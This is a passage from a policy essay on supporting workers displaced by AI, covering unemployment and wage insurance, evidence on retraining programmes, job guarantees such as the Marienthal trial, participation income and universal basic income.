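Most unemployment insurance pays a share of the old wage, while the proposed jobseeker's allowance pays everyone about the same. Suppose a lawyer who earned $150,000 and a cleaner who earned $25,000, each with two children, lose their jobs. Under the Wyden bill's formula, with a cap of $800 a week, the lawyer gets $800 and the cleaner $361. Both families need food and heating, so it is not obvious why a public scheme should pay the lawyer's more than twice as much.

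The best reason to tie benefits to past wages is that people plan their lives around what they earn. Goodin argues for compensation on the ground that people should be able to carry out plans they reasonably made, and that argument applies here. The lawyer's mortgage and the cleaner's rent both reflect their former pay, and neither worker can change these payments in a week. A flat $250 benefit replaces 52% of the cleaner's wage but only 9% of the lawyer's, so the lawyer might lose a home that a few more months of support would have saved.

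This argument gets weaker with time. A family can move somewhere cheaper within a year, and if AI has permanently lowered the value of a skill, a worker's old wage no longer reliably indicates what they can expect to earn. This is a reason to link benefits to past wages at first and then gradually move them toward a common amount.

A generous flat benefit can also leave low-paid workers little financial reason to return to work. Splitting the same $1,161 a week equally would give the lawyer and the cleaner about $580 each, more than the $481 the cleaner used to earn for a full week's work. A flat benefit low enough to avoid this problem would do little for people on middle incomes.

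Another defence of wage-linked benefits is that higher earners have paid for more cover, as they would with private insurance. This defence is weak in the United States, because some states fund benefits by taxing only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay. At the same tax rate, an employer there pays as much for a cleaner as for a lawyer. To justify larger benefits for higher earners on these grounds, states would first have to collect more tax on their pay. Third Way proposes updating the rules on employer taxes but does not say how.

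Buyers in Dworkin's fair insurance market would probably first buy enough cover to live on, since going hungry is worse than moving to a smaller house, and then partial cover for their existing way of life. A minimum payment for everyone who is looking for a job, plus a share of former pay up to a cap, roughly matches that. The Wyden bill comes close, but its jobseeker's allowance is only for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, so a low-paid part-time worker who qualifies for 75% of a very small wage could end up with less than $250. The bill would be fairer if the allowance were a minimum for everyone.

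Wage insurance raises the same issue more sharply, because it pays only people who once earned more. Suppose a former clerk who earned $45,000 and a new graduate both take jobs at $28,000. The TAA rules would pay the clerk $10,000 in all and the graduate nothing. Under a fixed benchmark, like the one in Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, both would receive the same amount, which would be $6,000 a year if the benchmark were $40,000. A cleaner who had earned $28,000 for twenty years and never lost a job would also receive it, unless the scheme required a recent spell of unemployment. That requirement would reward people for leaving a job before taking another.

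## Retraining

Unemployment benefits and wage insurance replace part of a displaced worker's lost income, but they do not change what the worker can do. The purpose of retraining is to teach people skills that employers still pay for. The insurance argument supports it only where it works. Politicians and companies use the word for several kinds of help:

- **Classroom retraining** is a course at a college or private school, usually leading to a certificate. In the United States the government often pays with a voucher and the worker picks the course.
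- **Sectoral training** is short training for jobs in one industry, which the provider designs with employers who are hiring. The provider usually screens applicants first and helps people who finish to find a job.
- **Apprenticeship** is a paid job that includes training, so the apprentice has an employer from the first day.
- **Job-search help** is advice on where to apply, help with a CV and matching with vacancies. It teaches no new occupation, but officials often count it as part of the same programmes.

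### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose 100 clerks lose their jobs and 20 of them take a course that teaches nothing useful. Those 20 are the most determined, and they find jobs at $45,000, as they would have without the course. The other 80 find jobs at $35,000. Comparing the two groups would make it look as if the course raised pay by $10,000. Conversely, if people with good prospects take jobs straight away and only those without offers enrol, a useful course can look useless.

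Comparing the same people's earnings before and after a course can overstate its benefit, because people tend to enrol just after their earnings have fallen, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip. A clerk who normally earns $10,000 a quarter, drops to $6,000 before enrolling and then recovers will seem to have gained $4,000 a quarter from the course, even if their earnings would have recovered without it.

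### Evidence on job-search help and courses

Choosing by lottery who is offered training removes both problems. In 2008 the Department of Labor began a randomized trial, known as the "Gold Standard" evaluation, of two Workforce Investment Act (WIA) programmes, one for low-income adults and one for people who had been laid off. In 28 randomly selected areas, researchers assigned job seekers by chance to one of three levels of service. The first group got basic information such as job listings, the second also got one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get money for training as well.

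One-to-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over 30 months, or 7% to 20% depending on the data source, according to Mathematica, the research firm that ran the evaluation. Access to money for training produced no clear gain. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) call the training result inconclusive, mainly because the programmes paid for only a minority of the group with access to that money to train, while many people in the other groups paid for courses another way. If 40% of one group and 30% of another take a course that raises earnings by $3,000, the groups' average earnings differ by only $300, which is hard to detect. Thirty months is also a short time in which to measure gains for someone who spends the first year studying.

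*What works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes in many countries. It found that average effects were close to zero in the first year after people finished a programme and larger after two to three years, especially for programmes that build skills.

Estimates of the value of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the American programme for workers displaced by trade, depend heavily on the evaluation method. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes a 2012 evaluation that compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not joined, and estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. But the evaluation followed people for only four years, and many participants finished their courses during the Great Recession.

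Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, got a much better result by using chance differences between the officials who decided TAA petitions. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others from the same industry, so similar groups of factory workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their petition. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 70% of workers and a strict one 50%, and the lenient investigator's workers go on to earn $5,000 more on average. That gain comes from the 20 extra workers approved in every 100, so approval is worth about $25,000 to each of them.

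Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. A gain of $50,000 would make up about two fifths of the $120,000 that the claims clerk loses over ten years.

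The yearly advantage shrank to nothing by the tenth year. It faded only in states where courses were short, which Hyman attributes to short vocational courses teaching skills that went out of date. The estimated return on the money spent was between 0% and 9.1% a year. Approval also brought about $15,000 a year in income support, so the $50,000 is the effect of the whole package, although Hyman finds signs that the lasting part came from training. Most of the workers came from stand-alone factories in rural areas, so the results may not apply to office workers, such as those at insurance companies.

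Even a good retraining programme does little if few people use it. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, but fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft compares this with an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s.

### Sectoral training and apprenticeships

Sectoral programmes have the best record in randomized trials. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials of programmes for low-wage workers and found lasting earnings gains of 12% to 34% after training. The gains came from getting people into better-paid occupations and industries.

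One of these programmes, WorkAdvance, ran through four providers in Tulsa, New York City and northeast Ohio. Researchers assigned 2,564 people by lottery between 2011 and 2013. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) reports that, after three years, the effects of sectoral programmes could last beyond the second year and in some cases grow. This is more encouraging than the TAA result, though it covers a much shorter period than Hyman's ten years.

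These results may not carry over to mass job loss. Providers screened applicants before the lottery, so the trials measured the effect of training only on people the providers thought suitable. Participants were also low-paid to begin with, and raising a wage of $20,000 is easier than restoring one of $50,000.

The success of sectoral training also depends on the number of vacancies. If local hospitals need 200 technicians, a course for 200 people can work very well, but 5,000 laid-off clerks taking it would compete for the same 200 jobs. Even at a small scale, some trained people get jobs that others would have got. Suppose 100 trained applicants fill 60 vacancies, when they would have filled 40 without the course. If the number of vacancies has not changed, 20 other people have missed out, and a trial that follows only its own participants will not measure that loss.

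Apprenticeships avoid training people for jobs that don't exist, because apprentices are hired before they are trained. But they depend on employers creating posts, and US employers have been cutting back on beginners in occupations exposed to AI.

### The Retrainability Index

Two recent studies use records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced WIA in 2014, to examine whether American public programmes help people move out of work that machines can do. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analysed more than 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023.

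Only 4.5% of these included formal training. In the rest, people got help such as job matching and career advice. The figure is low partly because about 80% of the records come from the federal employment service, which mainly helps people look for work. In the two main programmes for disadvantaged adults and dislocated workers, about 200,000 of 500,000 participants a year receive training vouchers, costing roughly $2,500 each.

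Jacobs and Canedy score each person's outcome on a scale from −1 to 1, which they call the Retrainability Index. Half the score is the change in pay. The other half measures whether the new job involves more or less routine work than the old one, split equally between mental and manual tasks:

Index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

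A person who returns to the same job at the same pay scores 0. People who had formal training scored 0.06 on average, and 61% of them scored above zero. Those who had not scored 0.04 on average, and 58% scored above zero. Among participants with adequate job records, 45% went back to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation.

Almost all of the improvement came from pay. About three quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but they had started on roughly half the earnings of the other participants, so part of the rise was probably a recovery from a temporary drop in earnings. Trainees moved on average into slightly more routine jobs, although Jacobs and Canedy describe the changes in trainees' tasks as modest improvements. The average change was 0.02 for routine mental work and 0.06 for routine manual work, and their formula subtracts both. Truck driving was the most common new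 job, at 16%, which fits this shift.

When Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar people who had not trained, formal training made almost no difference to the score (−0.009). Registered apprenticeships raised it by 0.038, the best result in the study, but that figure is based on 1,483 matched pairs. Apprentices were younger than other participants and more likely to have a job already, and the matching did not fully remove such differences.

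The scores also need caution because Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the version of the index based on people's actual occupations for only about 1% of the records. They left out people who had no earnings after the programme. Those people probably did worst, so the true results are likely to be worse.

### Retraining from jobs exposed to AI

The Retrainability Index measures routine work, which older computers could take over, rather than exposure to AI. A cashier who became a copywriter would score well, even though copywriting is exposed to AI. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) instead measures exposure, both to machine learning in general and to language models.

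The researchers paired each of about 108,000 trainees with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Both people in each pair had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with similar exposure to AI. They were also matched as closely as possible on characteristics such as age, sex, education and location.

Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter, or roughly 14%, more than the workers they were paired with. Their gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations. People who trained for a highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than exposed workers in general. In a later version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that gains for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024,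 mainly because these workers moved into less exposed work.

The study also estimates that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them after training tend to move into work that is better paid and more exposed to AI. But by this measure, a warehouse worker who became a better-paid bookkeeper would count as a success even if software were about to replace bookkeepers.

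The researchers could follow people for only three quarters after training, which is too short to show whether the gains fade as they did under TAA. They had usable occupation codes for 22% of training periods. Most of the training took place before employers used generative AI widely. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people in the sample could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing.

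The two studies draw on the same federal records but disagree about whether training helps. One reason is that they measure success differently. A clerk who becomes a better-paid truck driver gains on pay but loses points for doing routine work. Another reason is that neither study can observe workers' motivation. In the AI study, trainees and the workers they were paired with had earned similar amounts before the programme, which is reassuring. Caseworkers also decided who could train, which may have reduced the role of motivation, but they may have picked people they expected to do well. The randomized trial avoided this problem and found no clear gain, so a gain of $1,470 a quarter is probably closer to the best case than to the typical one.

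Most of the gains also came in years when employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate helps more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. In their review, Card, Kluve and Weber instead found signs of larger effects in weak labour markets. If Hyman and colleagues are right, training will help least when AI has reduced hiring.

### Pay, choice of course and age limits

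Someone who wants to retrain needs an income, a worthwhile course and a programme that will accept them. Sweden's transition study grant, which began in 2022, pays up to 80% of a person's wage, subject to a cap, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants choose the course, but it must strengthen their position in the labour market. They need about eight years of work experience and must be between their late twenties and early sixties. They can apply while still employed, so a clerk who expects to be replaced by software can start retraining before losing their job.

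Singapore's SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support, which began in 2025, resembles unemployment insurance. It pays up to S$6,000 over six months to people who lost their job involuntarily and had earned S$5,000 a month or less. To receive each payment, they must keep up activities such as applying for jobs, seeing a career coach or taking a course. For longer study, a separate allowance pays half of former income, up to S$3,000 a month, to citizens aged 40 and over while they take full-time courses from a government-approved list.

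American voucher holders can choose from more than 75,000 eligible programmes but have no comparable data on results, according to research cited by Jacobs and Canedy. The research also found that about 40% of participants went into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. An approved list protects people from bad courses, but officials also misjudge which jobs will last. A sensible compromise would let workers choose freely among providers that publish their former students' jobs and pay.

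Sweden's long work requirement and Singapore's minimum age both favour people with established careers. A graduate who has never found a first job would qualify for neither scheme.

### Who has to adapt

Most people who lose a job want another one, and paying for them to learn a new occupation respects that wish. One of Leibenluft's three principles for any new programme is that workers should be able to chart their own future. But Leibenluft also objects that company leaders often treat job losses from AI as inevitable and make it mainly the workers' responsibility to "retool". When an insurer replaces a clerk with software, for example, the insurer and its customers gain, while the clerk may spend a year studying and then start again at the bottom of another occupation.

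Governments can cover the fees and rent of workers who retrain, but the workers still have to do the studying and risk failing, and a new employer may not value their twenty years of experience in insurance claims. The objection that retraining burdens workers is therefore strongest when governments offer it in place of other help, because the worker's income then depends on whether the course works. It is much weaker when people can turn down the course without losing anything.

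Suppose a 58-year-old translator earns $30,000 a year from a shrinking business and plans to retire at 67. A two-year course costs $15,000 and leaves no time for paid work, so the total cost, including lost earnings, is $75,000. If the new occupation pays $10,000 a year more than translating would have, the translator earns an extra $70,000 in the seven years before retirement and ends up $5,000 worse off. For a 30-year-old with the same choice, the extra pay would total about $350,000 by age 67.

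If the gain fades, as it did under TAA, age matters less. If it starts at $10,000 and falls by $1,000 a year, the translator gains $49,000 and the 30-year-old $55,000, and the course is a bad investment for both. Long courses need lasting gains to pay off, but a short course that builds on existing skills, such as court interpreting for a translator, might be worth it at either age.

Older workers also tend to lose more when displaced. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that losses tend to grow with time in a job. Jacobs and Canedy found that 65% of participants in their early twenties had a positive outcome, compared with 47% of those in their early sixties. They suggest that some people would benefit more from income support than from training.

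None of this justifies barring the translator from a course, since some people of 58 want a new occupation for reasons other than pay. A fairer policy would offer the translator a choice between the course and support of similar value, such as wage insurance or an income until retirement.

Retraining can also lead people into occupations that are the next to shrink. In records from 2001 to 2007, the jobs that TAA trainees aimed for most often included office clerk and transcribing-machine operator, both of which involve work that AI can now do. Many displaced clothing workers trained as sewing machine operators. Truck driving, the most common destination for WIOA trainees, faces competition from self-driving vehicles.

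The value of a retraining course depends on how long the skill stays useful, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose a course raises pay by $5,000 a year until the skill becomes worthless. If the chance of that is 5% each year, the gain lasts 20 years on average and is worth $100,000, ignoring retirement. If the chance is 20%, the gain lasts five years on average and is worth $25,000. A course that is worthwhile at 5% may therefore not be at 20%.

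Some economists are more optimistic. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues) models the next twenty years and finds that even extreme improvements in AI leave long-run unemployment below 6.5%, because workers retrain and remain valuable. But this result depends on workers retraining successfully, and the trials leave doubt about whether they can.

When a public agency has steered people into an occupation that then collapses, the best remedy is to pay for a second course and give them an income while they take it.

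### Training as a condition of benefits

TAA required workers on extended benefits to prove regularly that they were enrolled, to keep them from collecting payments and waiting. Hyman found no evidence that the programme led people to delay looking for work. But the enrolment rule can also fill courses with people who want only the income. The furniture maker in the earlier example could collect $46,800 more by staying enrolled, which is a good reason to stay even if the course is useless.

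It is reasonable to require study in return for payments meant to make study affordable, like those in Sweden or the Transition Wages in the Wyden bill. Someone who declines the course still has ordinary unemployment insurance. Making ordinary benefits depend on training is much harder to defend, because a claimant who refuses a bad course could be left with nothing.

One argument for compulsory retraining is that taxpayers may ask for some effort in return for benefits. That supports requiring people to look for work, and buyers in the fair insurance market might accept such a rule because it would lower their premiums. They would accept compulsory courses only if the courses shortened claims by enough to cover their cost, and the evidence on ordinary classroom training does not show that. The WIA trial better supports requiring a meeting with an adviser, although it offered help without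 requiring people to take it.

Compulsion also removes the main moral attraction of retraining, that it helps people do what they want to do. The translator would have to take a course that probably costs more than it returns, or lose the money for rent. If a government does impose conditions, it is better to count job applications, coaching and courses, as Singapore does, than to accept only training.

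## The value of work and the case for guaranteed jobs

Retraining only helps people if there are jobs for them afterwards. If AI leaves too few, a government could give people without work an income, or it could create jobs for them. The choice depends largely on what a job gives people besides pay, and on whether they could get those things some other way.

### What a job gives people besides pay

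Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, list four benefits of work besides pay: skill and what people achieve with it, the chance to contribute to society, the company of colleagues, and recognition from others. A job can provide some of these without the rest. A gravedigger does something society needs but may get no company and little respect. A banker before the 2008 crash may have had skill, colleagues and status while doing work that was useless or harmful. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied unemployment in the 1930s, also counted a structured day among the benefits of work.

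Gheaus and Herzog do not claim that only a job can provide these things. They argue that most people have to work for a living, and someone with a job and a family has little time left to become a good pianist or run a club. This reason for caring about jobs is weaker if people have an income without one.

The philosopher John Danaher defends a life without jobs. In an essay published by IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, he explains that by work he means paid work, not activity in general. In another IEET essay, he divides the arguments against work into arguments that work is bad in itself and arguments that people could do something better with the time. The second group is more convincing because it applies even to people with decent jobs. A claims clerk who doesn't mind checking forms might still prefer to restore furniture, though the argument doesn't apply to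 a clerk who would rather be at the office.

In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns ask which benefits of work would still matter to justice if machines did most of it. They argue that people with a guaranteed income could find skill, community and meaning in sport, religion, politics or art. Contribution is harder to replace this way, because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs. Playing golf with a depressed friend may cheer him up, but society does not depend on it as it does on raising children. They suspect that contributing would matter less to people who no longer needed each other's labour. The emotional side of caring for children and the old would remain, and justice would require people to share that work equally.

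Their definition of work includes unpaid care and volunteering, so even contribution does not require a job. It requires only that something useful is left to do, which will be true for a long time.

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, summarizes evidence on how people fare without jobs. Losing a job against one's will lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income explains, and the effect grows with time out of work. Day-to-day mood changes much less, because many people enjoy their free time more than their work. Most retirees are satisfied with their lives, but the 20% to 30% who feel they were forced to retire do worse. Older people who volunteer for an hour or two a week tend to have better health and a stronger sense of purpose, although healthier people may also be more likely to volunteer.

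Social contact seems to depend on jobs less than Gheaus and Herzog suggest. European surveys found that unemployed people often see friends and family at least as much as employed people do, and that they cut back on clubs and outings mainly because they lack money. Recognition is harder to replace. In a German study, unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. They had gone from being unemployed to being retired, a status that other people respect.

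### A full salary for life

Suppose an insurer replaces a 40-year-old clerk with software and pays her full $50,000 salary, with normal raises, for the rest of her life. She has no lost pay for compensation or unemployment insurance to replace.

If she is glad to stop working, no one owes her anything more. The same is true if she wants another job and can get one, since she would then have two incomes. The difficult case is when she wants to work and no employer will hire her.

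Many people in her position would want to work. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, even in a study where the average prize was $7.2 million, though many used the money to work less or take unpaid leave. The clerk has a lottery winner's money but can't choose to keep working. Volunteering could restore her sense of contribution and fill her days, but her neighbours may still see her as someone nobody wanted to employ.

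A displaced worker who still has an income is probably still owed a real chance to do useful work that other people recognise, though it need not be her old job or full-time. A graduate who never found a first job has the same claim, so this chance is not compensation for automation. The graduate also has no income, so a government that could help only one of them should help the graduate.

The clerk's problem would be smaller if many people were in her position. A British study in the review found that unemployment harms people less when their partners or others in their region are also out of work. If AI displaces only some groups of workers, this protection will be weak.

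### The argument for a right to work

A **right to work**, in this debate, is a claim on the government for a paid job. (American "right-to-work" laws concern union fees.) The argument for it can be set out in six steps:

1. People have a strong interest in self-esteem, in developing their abilities and in relationships with others, as well as in having an income.
2. Most people depend on a paid job for these things.
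3. Some people who want a job cannot find one, through no fault of their own.
4. A government should protect an interest this strong if it can do so effectively and at a reasonable cost.
5. Guaranteeing jobs would be effective, and nothing less costly would work as well.
6. So the government should guarantee a job to anyone who wants one and cannot find one.

Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, disputes the fifth step. He argues that guaranteed jobs lose value because others are obliged to provide them, much as expressions of romantic love would be worth little if people had a right to them. He also argues that guaranteed employment costs too much for what it does, just as a right to water from glaciers would cost more than a right to clean water from any source. His alternative is a right to contribute, through paid or unpaid activity that benefits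 others, which a government could combine with a basic income.

The social theorist Jon Elster raised a similar doubt in the 1980s. If a government creates a job so that someone can feel useful, the worker may realise that nobody needed the work done, and then the job will not give them the self-respect it was meant to. Quartz's *The idea that everyone should have a job is so common* also reports his view that guaranteed jobs would have to be fairly unskilled, labour-intensive and short.

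This objection is convincing for invented tasks but not for useful ones. If a hospital is short of porters and the government pays for twenty more, patients get moved faster, whatever the reason for the funding. The risk of invented tasks grows with the size of the programme. A town that needs 200 extra carers and gardeners can give 200 people useful work, but if 2,000 people lose their jobs in one year, officials may have to invent tasks for most of them.

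### Whether the state would be taking sides

A government that creates jobs for people who want to work, but offers nothing similar to those who would rather paint or pray, seems to favour one idea of the good life. The political philosopher Richard Arneson raised this objection to a right to meaningful work in 1987. In *Meaningful Work and Market Socialism Revisited* (2009), he returned to the question of whether the state should promote such work even in a fair and democratic economy.

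In *Is Work Special?*, Arneson (1990) defends guaranteed jobs for poor people who are persistently unemployed, partly because offering jobs instead of cash keeps out "nonneedy bohemians". His criticism applies to governments that decide which jobs are fulfilling, and much less to those that simply offer work.

Parr, whose insurance argument also avoids judging how people should live, answers the charge in the Blog of the APA's *Justice in the Labor Market*. He argues that governments should promote particular kinds of work largely because, and to the extent that, people value them. An official can then fund jobs without claiming that work is good for anyone, just as a city can build football pitches without claiming that football is better than chess. The official needs only evidence that many people want jobs and cannot get them.

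The clerk's wish for a job is real even if, as some critics say, people want jobs only because their culture has taught them to. A government that ignored her wish would be imposing its own view of what she ought to want.

Neutrality also protects people who do not want a job. Danaher mentions the philosopher Andrew Levine, who thought neutrality implied some right to opt out of paid work. A job guarantee that replaced unemployment benefits would not be neutral, because people would have to take the job or go without. The argument therefore supports a guarantee only if it is voluntary and people who decline the job still receive an income.

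### The Marienthal trial

Jahoda did her research in Marienthal, an Austrian village where most residents lost their jobs when the only large factory closed. Marienthal is part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, where from October 2020 to March 2024 the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months.

Participants first took about eight weeks of training fitted to their needs. The service then subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, and a new social enterprise hired those who did not find one. Its staff did childcare, gardening, carpentry and renovation, and proposed projects of their own, such as a furniture workshop and a bike trail. People with health problems or family duties got shorter hours or different tasks. The jobs paid at least the minimum set by collective bargaining, about €1,500 a month in 2020. People could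 refuse a job without losing their benefits, but no one who was offered one after the training refused.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the programme in three ways. They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people, drew lots to decide who in each pair would start four months earlier, and compared those already in jobs with those still waiting. They also compared the municipality with a "synthetic" town, a weighted average of similar towns chosen to match its past unemployment. Finally, they compared participants with long-term unemployed people in three of those towns.

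In the lottery comparison, the programme raised average income from €888 to €1,280 a month. Scores on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the benefits of work on Jahoda's list with freedom from financial strain rose from 0.57 to 0.68. People felt more active and more recognised by others. Scores for shared purpose and a structured day also rose, but by too little to rule out chance, and there was no clear change in anxiety, depression or perceived social status. Participants reported higher status than people in the other towns, but so did those still waiting for a job. The trial gives some support to Elster's doubt, because it shows clearer gains in recognition than in the sense of doing something worthwhile with others.

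The money and the job came together, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement the same amount of cash would have produced. Only about 43 of the 62 people answered the survey, so it could easily have missed modest effects.

Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to below 1%, a larger drop than in any of the 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one point, but this result is much less certain because roughly three in ten of the comparison towns did as well or better. If the new jobs had pushed other workers out, short-term unemployment would have risen, but it did not clearly do so. People who had recently lost their jobs did not search less for work while they waited to qualify.

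Over three and a half years, participants spent 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs account for 93% of the difference, so the programme did little to move people into unsubsidised work.

INET Oxford forecast in a 2023 briefing that the programme would cost no more than paying benefits, at just under €30,000 per person a year. But Kasy and Lehner found that spending was 28% higher, at €1,092 a month per person instead of €850. Until the end of 2022, the extra cost of about €390 a month roughly equalled the extra income participants received, and some of it returned to the state in taxes.

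These results are weak evidence of what would happen after mass layoffs of office workers. The participants had been unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years on average. A minimum-wage job was an improvement for them, but most claims clerks would earn less in one than they did before. The social enterprise also had to find work for only a few dozen people at a time.

Larger programmes have had some success. The Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men in environmental work during the Great Depression. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found it added about a year to their lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. They also report that public employees are happier than private employees in Arab countries, where governments long provided citizens with secure, well-paid jobs. But many young people in the Gulf states stayed unemployed while waiting for a government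 job, and governments struggled to move citizens into private jobs after oil prices fell.

### Tom Steyer's proposal for California

Tom Steyer, a billionaire former hedge fund manager, published *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (Steyer, 2026) in May while running for governor. In it, he promised "a good-paying job with benefits" to every Californian "impacted by AI". Common Dreams (2026) called the plan the first of its kind from a statewide candidate.

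The state would have paid for jobs modernising the electricity grid, building and insulating homes, clearing vegetation to prevent wildfires, and expanding parks and public services. It would also have invested in health care, social services, education, training and apprenticeships. A new AI Worker Protection Administration would have managed the investments, and a tax on companies' use of AI would have funded them.

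Most of these jobs meet needs that exist anyway, which answers Elster's worry. But the plan doesn't specify a wage, a cost or how to decide who has been affected by AI. If each job cost the state a hypothetical $60,000 a year in pay, benefits and supervision, 100,000 jobs would cost $6 billion a year before any savings on unemployment benefits.

The plan is also inconsistent about who deserves a job. Steyer writes that every Californian should have a right to a meaningful job, yet the guarantee covers only people affected by AI. A cook whose restaurant closed would get nothing, and a graduate would have to show that AI was the reason no one had hired her. The non-income benefits of work matter as much to them as to a clerk whom software replaced.

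Steyer did not reach the general election, as *In California, a Former Biden Official Will Face Fox News Personality* (Washington, 2026) reports. The month Steyer published his plan, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to study AI's effects on workers and recommend ways to protect and retrain them, possibly including severance pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026).

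### Participation income

**Participation income** is a regular payment to people who contribute to society in an approved way. The British economist Tony Atkinson proposed it in the 1990s. Paid work, looking for work, studying, caring for relatives and volunteering would all count, and people who were retired or too ill to work would also receive it. It falls between a job guarantee, under which the government would have to find a displaced clerk a job, and a basic income, which she would receive whatever she did. She might qualify for a participation income by looking after her father or helping at a school.

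Paying a carer avoids much of Elster's problem, because no official has to invent a job for her. It also comes close to Desmond's right to contribute, and it would publicly treat unpaid care as a contribution. But payment does not change who provides care. Women do most unpaid care now, and payment might give them another reason to keep doing it alone, whereas Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think justice requires everyone to share it.

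Deciding what counts as work is also difficult. An illustrator who has lost her clients might spend her days drawing pictures that no one has asked for. If officials accept this as work, almost anything will qualify, but if they call it a hobby, they are judging which ways of life deserve support, which is Arneson's complaint about meaningful work.

Checking would also be expensive. Suppose a million people each receive $10,000 a year, and 5% of them do nothing that counts. Refusing those 50,000 people would save $500 million, but checking everyone at $400 each would cost $400 million. If officials also wrongly turned away 2% of the people who qualified, 19,000 would lose their income. Accepting a signed yearly statement instead would avoid most of these costs and mistakes, but it would also let through nearly everyone willing to sign.

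## Basic income and public shares in capital

A participation income that accepted any signed statement would come close to a **universal basic income** (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work. People sometimes use the name for schemes that pay quite different groups. A **means-tested minimum** tops up anyone whose income is below a set level. A **negative income tax** pays the full amount to people with no income and takes back part of it for each dollar they earn. Other schemes pay only people who have lost their jobs. If each paid at most $12,000 a year, three people would receive:

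| Scheme | Graduate with no income | Cook earning $16,000 | Lawyer displaced by AI, now earning $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Means-tested minimum | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Negative income tax, reduced by 50 cents per dollar earned | $12,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Payment to the displaced | $0 | $0 | $12,000 |

A UBI funded by a 50% tax on earnings would leave the cook exactly as well off as the negative income tax does, because the cook would receive $12,000 and pay $8,000. The practical difference is that a UBI arrives every month whatever the recipient earns, while someone who loses a job has to show that her income has fallen before the means-tested schemes pay her anything.

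### Why a universal payment is not compensation

Suppose AI reduces a lawyer's earnings by $70,000 a year and doesn't affect a neighbour's. A UBI of $12,000 a year would leave the lawyer $58,000 a year worse off and the neighbour $12,000 better off. A UBI large enough to fully replace the lawyer's lost earnings would cost about $19 trillion a year if paid to all of the roughly 270 million American adults, which is well over half of US GDP.

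Anyone who thinks the winners from automation owe displaced workers compensation for their losses therefore needs another policy besides UBI. UBI has other justifications, which apply as much to a graduate who never found a first job as to the lawyer.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs defends basic income as a matter of freedom. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that a right to do something is worth little without the means to do it. A clerk may legally leave a miserable job to look after her father, but she isn't really free to do so if she would lose her home. He thinks a just society gives as much of this real freedom as it can to the people who have least of it. Because people want different things from life, he would pay the income in cash, without conditions, at the highest level a country can sustain.

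Another argument treats UBI as each person's share of wealth that nobody alive created. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that landowners owed everyone else a rent for the land, and proposed a fund that would pay people a lump sum at 21 and a pension from 50. The size of the share depends on what counts as inherited wealth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of all income. Divided equally, 5% of US output would be roughly $4,500 a person each year. Inherited science and technology must be worth far more, but no one knows how much of today's output to credit to them.

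The usual objection to UBI is that it violates reciprocity. On this view, people who could contribute but choose not to are unfair to others if they still take a share of what others produce. Rawls, for example, thought that people who surf all day at Malibu had no claim on public funds.

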